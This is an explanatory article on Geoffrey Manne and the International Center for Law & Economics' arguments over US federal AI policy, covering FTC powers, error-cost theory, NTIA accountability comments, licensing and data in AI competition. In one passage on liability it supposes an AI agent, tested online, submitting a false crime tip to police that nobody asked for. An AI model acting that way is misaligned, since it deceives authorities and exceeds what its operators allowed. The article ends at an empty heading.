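# Geoffrey Manne on US federal AI policy: the FTC, executive orders and agency comments

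## Geoffrey Manne, ICLE and the federal powers in dispute

Geoffrey A. Manne is an American scholar of antitrust, the law that protects competition between firms. He founded and leads the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy centre in Portland, Oregon. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have filed comments on artificial intelligence (AI) with US federal agencies. They argue that AI needs no general regulator, that enforcers should be slow to intervene in AI markets, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should stay within the powers Congress gave it. For most of that time their opponents were Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, the Biden administration, and the scholars and advocates who supported them.

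ICLE is named after law and economics, an approach to judging legal rules by their effects on incentives, costs and welfare. According to ICLE's *About Us*, Manne's father, Henry Manne, was one of the founders of the field and set up its first academic centre in 1973. Geoffrey Manne took both his degrees at the University of Chicago, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's profile, *Geoffrey A. Manne*. He defends the Chicago school of antitrust thought, which is named after the university.

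ICLE describes its funders only by type, as "affiliated institutions, industry partners, and individuals", and InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, reports that it does not disclose its donors. The most specific criticism is in *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers* (2018) by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog on large technology firms, which called ICLE Google-funded. It said Manne had disclosed Google's support to Congress and in some op-eds, but in only four of ten papers on matters important to the company between 2010 and 2016. ICLE says it is independent: it takes no government grants, does no "contract" research and lets its scholars choose their subjects. This addresses who sets its agenda but does not answer the complaint about disclosure. Industry money does not clearly separate Manne from his opponents, though. The Tech Transparency Project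 also listed Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton, two prominent critics of his view of antitrust, because they consulted for firms that had advised Google.

### What the agencies can do

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", such as a dominant firm's efforts to shut out rivals, and, to protect consumers, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable customers, as Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, explained in a comment to the agency. It need not show that the claim fooled any particular person. A practice is unfair to consumers if it causes substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Congress never defined "unfair methods of competition" in this way, and commissioners have long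 argued over how far the phrase reaches beyond the other antitrust laws. The FTC can investigate, demand information, bring cases before its own administrative judges or in federal court, and settle with consent orders, which bind only the firms that sign them.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against cartels and monopolisation. It shares merger review with the FTC and, unlike the FTC, can bring criminal charges. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy but has no power to regulate AI companies. In 2023 it issued a request for comment on AI, a public invitation to submit evidence and argument before an agency reports or acts. The request could lead directly only to recommendations.

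The legal instruments in these disputes also differ in force. Statutes passed by Congress bind everyone they cover. An agency rule binds private firms too, but only if a statute authorizes it, and normally only after the agency has published a draft, taken comments and answered the significant ones. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It creates no duties for private firms unless a statute supports it, and a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI.

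A policy statement sets out how an agency reads the law and what sort of case it plans to bring, but the agency must still prove a breach of the statute in each case. The FTC proposed such a statement in July 2026. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) summarises the commission's view that AI companies may deceive consumers when they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed purposes. Ignoring the statement would not in itself break the law, but many firms would probably comply anyway because a federal lawsuit is expensive even for the winner.

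Anyone can file a public comment, but it binds nobody. Comments are useful partly for the information they contain. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy group that urged the FTC to take comments on its AI statement, cited the Justice Department's view that agencies learn things from comments that they could not find out alone. In a rulemaking, comments also have some legal force, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Agencies have no comparable duty to answer comments on policy statements and general inquiries. All three AI filings that Manne signed responded to invitations to comment on statements or inquiries of this kind, not on proposed rules.

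### Act early, or apply the law as harms appear

Khan based her case for early action on the internet platforms of the 2000s, often called "Web 2.0". In her view, government failed to see how much data mattered, let mergers through, and allowed the first big firms to entrench themselves. "We don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI", she said. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) quote this remark in order to dispute it in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. They also quote Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Antitrust Division, who warned in May 2024 that AI's need for data and computing power could give already dominant firms a substantial advantage.

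ICLE's scholars would start from identifiable harms. In *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) told the NTIA to ask first how existing laws cover a given harm. They wrote that government should consider new controls only where an AI technology causes a new kind of harm or one that existing law does not cover. On competition, Manne and colleagues complained that enforcers were "champing at the bit" when they should have been re-examining their assumptions about data and dominance.

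Before generative AI was an issue, Manne set out his broader philosophy for a House antitrust subcommittee in *Requested Statement on Antitrust in Digital Markets* (Manne, 2020). He contrasted people who see the economy as something that laws and courts construct from above with people who see it as "a messy discovery process". He placed himself in the second group and called for "restraint, reflecting the state of our knowledge". He still wanted enforcers to use current law where they could identify harm, and he suggested that Congress fund research by the antitrust agencies and make them explain their decisions, including decisions not to sue.

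The two positions are closer than they sound, because Khan also relied mostly on existing statutes. In competition policy, the disagreement is therefore largely about when an enforcer should act and how much evidence it needs first. Whether to write new law for AI is a separate question, and people who agree on one can disagree on the other.

### The error-cost argument

The preference for waiting rests on a theory of legal mistakes. Frank Easterbrook, then a Chicago law professor and later a federal judge, gave its best-known version in a 1984 article, "The Limits of Antitrust". Courts will sometimes punish good conduct (a false positive) and sometimes permit bad conduct (a false negative), because the two can look alike. ICLE's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook* relays his argument that good law minimizes the combined burden of harmful practices that escape, good practices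 that the law condemns or deters, and the expense of running the system.

Counting the costs of errors this way favours neither side, but Easterbrook went on to say that courts in doubt should lean towards excusing a practice. Manne (2020) quotes his reasons at length in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*. Easterbrook argued that most cooperation between firms is beneficial, so an unfamiliar form of it probably is too. If a court wrongly fails to act, in his view, monopoly prices attract new competitors who in time undo the mistake, whereas nothing automatically undoes a mistaken Supreme Court precedent. He also argued that a good practice may cut the cost of every unit a firm makes, while a monopolistic one does harm only to the extent that it reduces output.

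Manne also offered an explanation of why legal errors last. Customers and rivals hurt by a harmful merger can complain to another enforcer or sue. But when a firm never tries a good practice for fear of a lawsuit, there is no evidence of what was lost and nobody to complain. An overly strict rule can also be hard to correct because the clearer it is, the fewer firms break it, and the fewer cases give judges a chance to reconsider it. His example is *Dr. Miles*, the 1911 decision that made it automatically illegal for a manufacturer to fix its retailers' prices. According to Manne, economists had firmly turned against its reasoning by about 1960. The Supreme Court did not overrule it until 2007.

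In *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, Manne and Joshua Wright, a law professor who later served as an FTC commissioner, argued that economists have tended to attribute new business practices to monopoly at first and recognize their benefits only later, and that courts have shown similar hostility. If that pattern holds, enforcers are most likely to misjudge the practices they have had the least time to study, including those that involve new technology.

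An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a large cloud company signs an exclusive deal with an AI start-up, and the FTC must decide whether to block it. If the deal is harmful, it costs consumers $2 billion a year until new competitors erode the company's advantage. If it is beneficial, blocking it costs $1 billion a year for the ten years the courts need to correct the mistake, or $10 billion in total. The example ignores legal fees and treats a dollar in ten years as worth a dollar now. The expected cost of waiting is the chance that the deal is harmful times the total harm. The expected cost of acting is the chance that it is beneficial times $10 billion.

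| Chance the deal is harmful | Years the harm lasts | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | $2.0 billion | $7.5 billion | Wait |
| 60% | 4 | $4.8 billion | $4.0 billion | Act |
| 25% | 20 | $10.0 billion | $7.5 billion | Act |

The answer reverses if the probability of harm rises enough, or if it stays at 25% but the harm lasts more than 15 years. In general, if F is the loss from a false positive and N the loss from a false negative, acting has the lower expected loss when the probability of harm exceeds F / (F + N).

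The table omits an option that real agencies often use, which is to wait and then look again. Suppose the harm would last 20 years, but the FTC learns after two years which kind of deal it was and can still undo it. The expected cost of waiting then falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, and waiting becomes the better choice. But if the start-up's rivals have closed by then and no court order can bring them back, the expected cost stays at $10 billion. Much of the disagreement between Khan and ICLE is about which of these cases better describes AI.

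### Whether market power corrects itself

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts the error-cost framework but disputes the assumptions conservatives use when applying it. He mainly doubts that new competitors arrive often and fast enough to limit the harm from false negatives. Defenders of self-correction had pointed to General Motors, IBM, Kodak, Xerox and U.S. Steel as near-monopolies that eroded over time. Baker replies that these positions generally lasted for decades. He also cites a study of 81 international cartels, which survived for more than eight years on average even though antitrust enforcement cut most of them short. Incumbents can also attack the rivals whose competition is supposed to correct the market, as Microsoft did when it protected its dominance in computer operating systems by excluding the browser and Java technologies that threatened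 it.

Other critics, Herbert Hovenkamp and Fiona Scott Morton, have argued that if markets tend towards market power, enforcers should worry more about false negatives. In *Antitrust Error Costs*, Hovenkamp says that Easterbrook used a well-established idea to rationalise a bias against enforcement.

In his reply, Manne concedes that Baker's doubts about entry are "largely unobjectionable". He says Easterbrook never claimed that markets always correct themselves or do so quickly, only that they do it more readily than the legal system corrects its own mistakes. He disputes the evidence that market power is rising. When an efficient national chain opens branches in new towns, for instance, national concentration can rise even as local shoppers gain a choice. He grants that evidence for Easterbrook's presumption "is not easy to come by", but says evidence against it is just as scarce.

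The presumption is therefore a starting guess about how long two kinds of mistake last, and each side backs its guess with selected cases. *Dr. Miles* stood for 96 years, but in 1977 the Supreme Court dropped another strict rule on how manufacturers control their distributors after only ten years, so bad precedents do not always last. Baker's examples are cartels that the authorities caught, and they may not be typical. More recently, ICLE's *False Positives, Real Casualties* has presented the government's challenge to the merger of JetBlue and Spirit Airlines as a false positive. The deal died after the challenge, and Spirit then went bankrupt and left the market. That outcome is awkward for the enforcers, but Spirit would also have disappeared as a separate airline under the merger, and the sequence of events alone cannot establish how much passengers lost. Evidence from airlines and resale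 prices also cannot show how long a lead in data, chips or distribution lasts, which is what matters for AI.

### Main documents, 2023 to 2026

- **12 June 2023:** ICLE's response to the NTIA on AI accountability. Manne signed it, fifth of six names, after Kristian Stout, Brian Albrecht, Mikołaj Barczentewicz and Eric Fruits and before Julian Morris.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden's Executive Order 14110 and, on the same day, the FTC's comment to the Copyright Office on AI, which included its warning about dominant technology firms.
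- **15 July 2024:** ICLE's comments to the Justice Department on competition in AI. Manne signed first, with Dirk Auer, Stout, Lazar Radic and Mario Zúñiga.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump's Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump's Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI.
- **1 July 2026:** the FTC's proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.
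- **24 July 2026:** ICLE's comment on that statement, by Ben Sperry, Daniel Gilman and Manne, as ICLE reported in *Ben Sperry Mentioned in Tech Times on FTC AI Policy Statement*.
- **2026:** ICLE's *The FTC’s AI Accuracy Statement Needs a Fact Check*, a blog digest of the July comment, which ICLE published separately from the filing that Manne signed.

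## Whether AI needs its own regulator

### The case for accountability rules

The NTIA opened its inquiry in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked how companies could prove to outsiders that their AI systems are lawful, safe and effective. Most of the questions were about what audits, impact assessments and certificates should cover, when in a system's life they should happen, and whether the law should require them. The agency singled out AI partly because these systems learn from data that can change over time, so their behaviour may shift in ways that are hard to understand. Some governments had already acted, including New York City, which had passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.

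Supporters of such rules wanted companies to carry the burden of proof. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, in *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023), wrote that firms that develop or deploy AI products must show that the products are safe and effective, and must keep showing it for as long as they are in use. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, argued in its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) that accountability practices achieve nothing meaningful without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023), in *Response to the NTIA’s Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, asked for a legal right to inspect algorithmic systems and demand changes to them, arguing that the public cannot otherwise protect itself. Princeton CITP (2023), a university centre for technology policy,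 recommended several overlapping mechanisms rather than one.

These demands stem from a practical problem of evidence. Someone unlawfully rejected for a job by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told the NTIA that such a person may lack the information even to file a lawsuit. If so, existing law could go unused even if its rules are adequate.

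NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, according to its *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). Individuals sent about 1,250 of them. About 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and industry supplied nearly half of those.

Ellen Goodman was the principal author of the agency's conclusions, published as *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). The report described accountability as a chain in which companies disclose information, evaluators use it to test systems, and courts, regulators and customers act on the results. Most of its eight recommendations were mild. Under them, the government would help write audit guidelines, standardise disclosures and clarify liability. It would also fund research, datasets for testing and trained staff, and require its contractors to manage AI risks soundly.

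The other two recommendations went further. One was that federal agencies should require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed, in some cases before release. The other was that the government should build up "cross-sectoral" capacity to handle AI risks that appear in many industries, for instance by keeping a database of incidents. Goodman left open whether this capacity should belong to existing agencies or a new one, and conceded that the auditing profession was not yet mature enough for the government to require audits of every high-risk system.

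### One law for many technologies

ICLE's response to the NTIA, which Manne signed with five colleagues, begins with the definition of AI. The agency had borrowed one that covers any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence its surroundings. Stout and colleagues object that this could include virtually all software. They point out that language models differ significantly from the diffusion models that generate pictures, and that a film recommendation may need only basic statistics. They use the term "regulatory overaggregation" for putting different technologies and harms under one legal category, which hides the differences between them. They expect a law this broad to burden harmless programs and also to miss some real harms, because regulators would have to simplify it to administer it.

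Easterbrook, whose error-cost argument ICLE also relies on, put forward a well-known version of this idea in 1996, when he wrote that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse". Ordinary contract and injury law covers people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, without special rules for horses. Stout and colleagues also cite the Obama administration, which in 2011 declined to treat nanotechnology as a single category and told agencies to look at how it changed the risks and benefits of each application.

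They then contrast privacy with intellectual property. Publishing someone's intimate pictures without consent and selling a phone's location to bounty hunters are both privacy harms, but selling the location raises questions of stalking and physical safety that a general right "to be let alone" does not capture. They think intellectual property law avoids this problem because Congress wrote separate statutes for copyright, patents and trademarks, and courts borrow ideas between them where that helps.

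Privacy is an awkward example, though, because American privacy law is already split by industry and type of data, and some of the businesses subject to it dislike the result. Goodman cites comments from the Business Roundtable, which wanted a federal privacy law to align compliance across the country, and from CTIA, the wireless industry's association, which complained of fragmentation. The intellectual property example is also weaker than it seems. The Patent and Trademark Office administers two quite different bodies of law, so laws can share an agency without being combined into one statute.

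Commenters broadly agreed that rules should fit the sector, as ICLE wanted, and Goodman did not propose one statute for all AI. Goodman argued that some sector regulators lack the expertise to write such rules, and that a general-purpose model can carry the same fault into hospitals, banks and schools. Boston University and University of Chicago researchers suggested a "meta-agency" that would set baseline safety rules and lend expertise to the others. Overaggregation is a strong objection to a single rulebook for everything called AI, but a much weaker one to a central office that helps other agencies apply their own rules.

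### Harmful uses and general tools

If AI is not a sensible legal category, Stout and colleagues propose that the law target harmful conduct instead. They give the example of a camera. A burglar may use one to study a house, but the law punishes the burglary and does not set up an accountability system for cameras. They make a similar point about predictive policing, which European legislators wanted at the time to ban as a use of AI. In ICLE's filing, they ask whether the harm is in the AI or in the practice if police could get 80% of the same results from public data and spreadsheets.

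The signatories cite the 1984 Betamax case on tools with both good and bad uses. Film and television companies had sued Sony because people used its video recorders to copy programmes. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony, holding that recording a programme to watch later was fair use and that Sony was not liable for its customers' infringements, because the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Copyright owners could still pursue people who made illegal copies. The signatories accept that a few objects, such as switchblades, have so little lawful use that a ban makes sense, but regard these as exceptions.

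The comparison with Betamax is weaker when an AI company runs the model itself. Sony had no control over a recorder once a customer took it home, but a company that hosts a chatbot on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the system or cut off a user. Goodman noted that developers have privileged knowledge of their systems and may be best placed to manage certain risks. That is a reason to ask more of them than of Sony, although it applies less to models that anyone can download.

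ICLE's main test case is deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The filing describes them as a new form of forgery and lists existing remedies in New York and federal law, including defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, false endorsement and sometimes copyright. All of these require the victim to find the culprit and sue. Congress evidently thought that was insufficient for sexual images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act contradicts ICLE's claim that existing law was enough, but it follows ICLE's method of addressing a specific harm without regulating the underlying technology.

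### Licensing and rivals' costs

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the United States needed an AI regulator with the power to license. In its filing, ICLE opposes this except perhaps for narrow uses such as military weapons. It argues that a company that needs permission before selling code will bring products to market late, and may have to wait even to correct errors. The signatories expect officials who cannot settle the trade-offs to block products out of caution, and they warn that too much caution can itself do harm. They cite research finding that lower energy consumption led to more deaths when Japan cut back on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident.

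They compare AI with chemicals, which different agencies regulate according to use, rather than with nuclear power, which has its own regulator. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because sector agencies handle many chemical risks, but under the Toxic Substances Control Act the Environmental Protection Agency also reviews most new industrial chemicals before anyone may manufacture them.

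The argument about competition is more original. A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The filing uses the example of a regulation that costs each company $1 million a year. If a large firm sells 10 million subscriptions a year and a small one sells 50,000 (these sales figures are invented), the regulation costs the large firm 10 cents per subscription and the small firm $20.

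| Rule | Large firm's cost per subscription | Small firm's cost per subscription |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year for every firm | $0.10 | $20.00 |
| $1 million a year, small firms exempt | $0.10 | $0 |
| Fee of $0.10 per subscription | $0.10 | $0.10 |

If the small firm had been making $10 on each subscription, the first rule turns its annual profit of $500,000 into a loss of the same size, and it will probably close. If all its customers then move to the large firm, which earns $30 a year on each, the large firm gains $1.5 million, pays $1 million for compliance and ends up $500,000 better off. If only half of them move, it gains $750,000 and ends up $250,000 worse off. The gain could be much larger if several small rivals were in the same position.

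A rule can also help a dominant firm by raising prices, without driving competitors out of the market. The filing draws on the economist Oliver Williamson, who studied an alleged agreement between a coal company and a miners' union to raise wages. He showed that a dominant firm can profit from higher wages if they raise smaller competitors' costs by more than its own. If those competitors set the market price and a regulation adds $2 to their cost per unit, the dominant firm can charge up to $2 more. It gains as long as its own cost rises by less than its price. None of this requires bad faith, and the signatories do not accuse OpenAI of any.

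The table also shows that the argument fails if small developers are exempt or if charges rise with sales, because either removes the disadvantage. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Biden's Executive Order 14110, can have a similar effect. But an exempt small firm can still build a dangerous product, and a growing firm may face a sudden jump in costs when it loses the exemption. Goodman lists other ways to reduce compliance costs, such as shared audit standards and official help.

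Commenters also disagreed about how large the cost would be. The US Chamber of Commerce put audits at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another group called the cost modest compared with the total cost of development. Both can be right, because a requirement that costs $1 million adds 1% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on a model, but is five times the budget of a start-up that adapts someone else's model for $200,000.

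ICLE's filing cites an unexpected ally, Tim Wu, formerly Biden's adviser on technology and competition, who also opposed licensing as bad for competition. Goodman quoted ICLE's warning about delay and accepted that mandatory licensing could favour incumbents, so its benefits "have to be balanced against facilitating easy entry". But Goodman also thought a little extra friction before release could give oversight time to catch up. In its comment, OpenAI asked for licences only for future generations of the most capable models. The complaint about licensing ordinary code largely doesn't apply to that proposal, but the proposal could still protect OpenAI from a challenger trying to reach the frontier.

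### Explanations and liability

The NTIA listed "explainable" among the desirable qualities of AI systems. ICLE's filing urges the agency to resist this. The signatories argue that nobody may be able to say exactly how a large model arrived at a given output, so a strict duty to explain could in practice outlaw such models. They add that many users are content with a "black box" as long as its results are accurate. If regulators insist on transparency, the signatories would have them look at how a company develops its system, what goes into it and which guidelines its developers follow. Much of what Goodman wanted companies to disclose is of this kind, including training data, test results and known limitations.

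People subject to a decision may care more about reasons than people who use a product do, and existing law sometimes entitles them to an explanation. Goodman reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders must explain credit denials even when an algorithm made the decision. In lending, therefore, ICLE's advice to apply existing law conflicts with its advice to resist explainability. The conflict is manageable if a lender can give the main reasons for a refusal without tracing every calculation, but a lender that cannot do even that should probably not use the system.

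The filing suggests that the NTIA study strict liability or product liability instead of explanations and licences. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Product liability makes sellers responsible for harm from defective goods. The signatories argue that either would push developers to prevent their products from causing harm and would assure customers of compensation when something goes wrong. Liability also spares small firms some of the cost of licensing, since a company pays when its product does damage rather than before it has sold anything. However, insurers may charge new firms heavily, and a bankrupt firm can't compensate the people it harmed.

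Goodman agreed that liability mattered but treated the details as unsettled, including how to divide responsibility between the company that builds a model and the one that deploys it, and whether a victim should have to prove fault. Goodman recommended that the government bring legal experts and affected communities together to work on these questions. Independent testing and liability also support each other, because an audit report can help a victim prove a case.

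### Prediction engines and general intelligence

Manne and his co-signatories took discrimination, crime and job losses seriously, but they rejected fear of a superhuman AI as a basis for regulation. In ICLE's filing they called the systems of 2023 "essentially just advanced prediction engines", nowhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn any intellectual task a person can do. They thought it highly unlikely that anyone would create AGI by accident by connecting a few thousand such engines. AI scientists and other public figures had just signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Manne and his co-signatories called such talk "irresponsible", though they conceded that their presumption about AGI might need revisiting as the technology progressed.

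AI has progressed a great deal. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It has found that this "time horizon" doubles within months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the figure has since grown well beyond that.

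METR's figures undermine the filing's reasoning, which inferred what AI systems could do from how they work. A language model still generates text by prediction, but that turned out to reveal little about how long a task it could finish. The figures do not measure general intelligence, let alone the chance of extinction, and METR's tasks leave out most of what people do for a living. Even so, by the filing's own terms, it is now time to revisit the presumption.

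Fast progress also makes ICLE's preference for waiting riskier, because regulators have less time to learn about one generation of systems before the next arrives. The METR evidence better supports duties for the few companies that build the most capable models than a regulator for all AI, and that group is narrow enough that overaggregation is hardly a problem. Neither Manne nor ICLE appears to have publicly revised the 2023 passage, though ICLE later came to support uniform national rules on AI.

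### Harm without a human wrongdoer

ICLE also assumes that a person is responsible for each misuse of AI. It argued in its 2023 filing that if a criminal uses ChatGPT to commit fraud, the law should look at "the action of the criminal and the harm he causes", not at the AI. This reasoning works well for fraud but less well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and can do things that nobody asked for.

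Suppose a company tests an agent on the live internet. Nobody tells the agent to contact the police, but it submits a false crime tip through a form on a police website. The website's filter treats the tip as spam, and nobody outside the company learns where it came from.

Existing law would cover such a case only in part. Offences that require knowingly lying have no obvious defendant when no person knew of the lie. Senator Dick Durbin had warned the NTIA of a version of this problem, in which automated systems could let their users escape laws that require "intent". Negligence law is more promising, since liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care when it gave an agent internet access. But a claimant normally has to prove actual damage, and a tip that goes into a spam folder causes very little. Product liability is also a poor fit, because courts have disagreed about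 whether software is a product, and a company still testing its agent has not sold it to anyone.

Strict liability would fit better because it requires neither a guilty mind nor proof of carelessness, though a legislature or court would first have to extend it to AI agents. ICLE's filing had suggested studying that extension. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with its advice under the heading "Focus on the harm and the wrongdoers, not the innovators", because in such a case the innovator is the only party left to hold responsible.

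Even strict liability would not make a company disclose an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed. A duty to report serious incidents to the kind of database Goodman proposed would address that gap. It would probably need a new statute, but an existing agency could run it.

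## Whether large technology firms threaten competition in AI

### The FTC's case under Khan

Khan's main concern was who controls the things developers need to build AI. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) summarised an essay Khan had just published in the New York Times, in which she wrote that "a handful of powerful businesses" controlled the data, computing power and cloud services (computers rented out over the internet) on which start-ups rely. A company that rents out computers and also builds its own AI has a reason to overcharge rivals who rent from it, or to turn them away. Khan told a Stanford audience in November 2023 that the FTC was particularly worried about "excessive" prices and "coercive" demands, according to *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I* (Crawford, 2023).

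Khan's essay gave two examples of antitrust action that she thought helped innovation. The government sued IBM in 1969, when it had 70% of the computer market. IBM began to sell its software separately from its machines under that pressure, and Khan credited this change with "trillions of dollars of growth". AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its 23 local telephone companies, and Bove cites a study that found a 19% rise in telecommunications patents between 1981 and 1990. But IBM and AT&T had dominated their industries for years before the government sued, so their history supports strong remedies against monopolists more than it supports acting before anyone has a monopoly. Khan relied on the internet platforms of the 2000s to support acting that early.

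In an October 2023 comment to the Copyright Office, which Manne and colleagues quote, the FTC warned that large technology firms controlled both computing power and stores of training data, and might use them to "unlawfully entrench their market positions". Khan was more careful in a 2024 conversation at the University of Chicago, which ProMarket transcribed. She said the FTC was looking for bottlenecks at every stage, from chips and cloud services to foundation models (large general models on which developers build other products) and applications. Some bottlenecks might have arisen lawfully, but a company could still break the law by exploiting one to extend a monopoly. She also wanted to make sure that companies were not using partnerships with start-ups to avoid merger review.

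In July 2024 Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), including Khan and Kanter, set out similar concerns on behalf of European, British and American enforcers in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. They accepted that some partnerships would do no harm, but warned that large firms could use others to "coopt competitive threats". They wanted to act before any harm became "entrenched or irreversible", and the error-cost argument for waiting is weakest when harm is hard to undo.

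In January 2024, the FTC also ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Its technology staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

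The companies' own documents support Khan's account of computing power. One cloud firm wrote that the quality of AI systems was "mostly constrained" by how much computing their developers could use for training. In 2023, a cloud firm also admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not sign long contracts. The staff suggested that a cloud firm with a stake in one developer might limit what it supplied to others, but did not find that any had done so.

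The partnerships also gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google a close view of companies they compete with, since all three cloud firms build AI models themselves. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It can also be difficult for a developer to leave its cloud partner. Amazon and Google rent out AI chips they design but do not sell them, so a developer that has written its software for those chips would have to change chips as well as cloud provider. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and was apparently still moving them 17 months later.

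In the FTC's announcement, Khan said the findings showed how partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff had been more cautious, writing that an analysis of the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work. Ferguson voted to publish the findings, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he told readers to skip the chapter on possible consequences or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. Yet Ferguson, a Republican who became FTC chairman three days later, shared some of Khan's concern and wanted the agency to ensure that large technology firms did not control AI innovators in order to blunt a threat to themselves.

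### Data-network effects

More than half of ICLE's July 2024 filing to the Justice Department is about data. Manne and his four co-authors mainly dispute the importance of data-network effects, the feedback loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Their example is Grammarly, a writing assistant that learns from its users' corrections. If such a loop is strong enough, a newcomer with a better design may never catch up. Some economists add that a company can use data from one market to enter and dominate another.

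Enforcers had already acted on this theory. The European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, only if Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. The FTC cited Meta's data on virtual-reality users when it tried and failed to stop Meta from buying a fitness app.

Manne and colleagues object that if data is a barrier to entry because it improves a product, then so is any other improvement, and competition itself becomes suspect. This is a good reason not to punish a company merely for having data. But a market can be hard to enter even when nobody has done anything wrong, and an enforcer deciding whether to wait needs to know how hard entry is.

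Their main empirical claim is that data has diminishing returns. In a hypothetical example, a product with data from one million users makes errors 10% of the time, and each doubling of the data removes a tenth of the remaining errors. Data from another million users would lower the error rate to 9%, but lowering it to 8.1% would take data from two million more.

| Users | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.0% |
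| 2 million | 9.0% |
| 32 million | 5.9% |
| 64 million | 5.3% |

Diminishing returns weaken data-network effects but don't rule them out. The first extra million users cut the error rate by one point, while the last 32 million cut it by only 0.6 points. A rival with half the leader's users could make up that 0.6-point difference with better engineering or a lower price. But if customers always choose the most accurate product, even a small lead can attract most of them.

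The filing cites two reviews of the research that found little evidence of increasing returns to data. Both reviews appeared before ChatGPT, and Manne and Dirk Auer, who co-wrote the filing, also wrote one of them. The other side had no better evidence. According to the filing, an influential 2019 report for the British government cited only two empirical studies on the advantage that data gives incumbents, and the two studies contradicted each other.

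ICLE also argues in the filing that developers can rely largely on public datasets, and gives GSM8K as an example. This is a poor example because GSM8K contains only about 8,500 school mathematics problems. The FTC's staff noted that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which they estimated to be as much text as 112 million novels. Much of that kind of material is public, so ICLE's broader point may still hold. But the staff added that developers had already used a large part of the public internet, which makes private data more valuable, and that the owners of large platforms have plenty of it. ICLE answers that developers can use artificial data or select data more carefully. Both can work, although the staff cited research in which models got worse after training on text written by other models.

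ICLE's best evidence in 2024 was the success of OpenAI, which had far less data of its own than Google or Meta. In its filing, ICLE attributed this success to engineering and compared it with Google's victory over Yahoo and TikTok's rise against Instagram. It reported that ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. Those figures were 15 months old when ICLE filed them, and they came from an article headlined "As ChatGPT Growth Flattened in May, Google Bard Rose 187%". They show that Google's data did not give it an early lead, but not whether Google would catch up, and ICLE acknowledged that the position might change.

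They also warned that remedies can backfire. In one economic model they cited, making companies share data helps consumers when one company is far ahead, because the laggard becomes a stronger competitor. When the companies are evenly matched, sharing hurts consumers, because each company has less reason to offer low prices to win users and their data.

### Computing power

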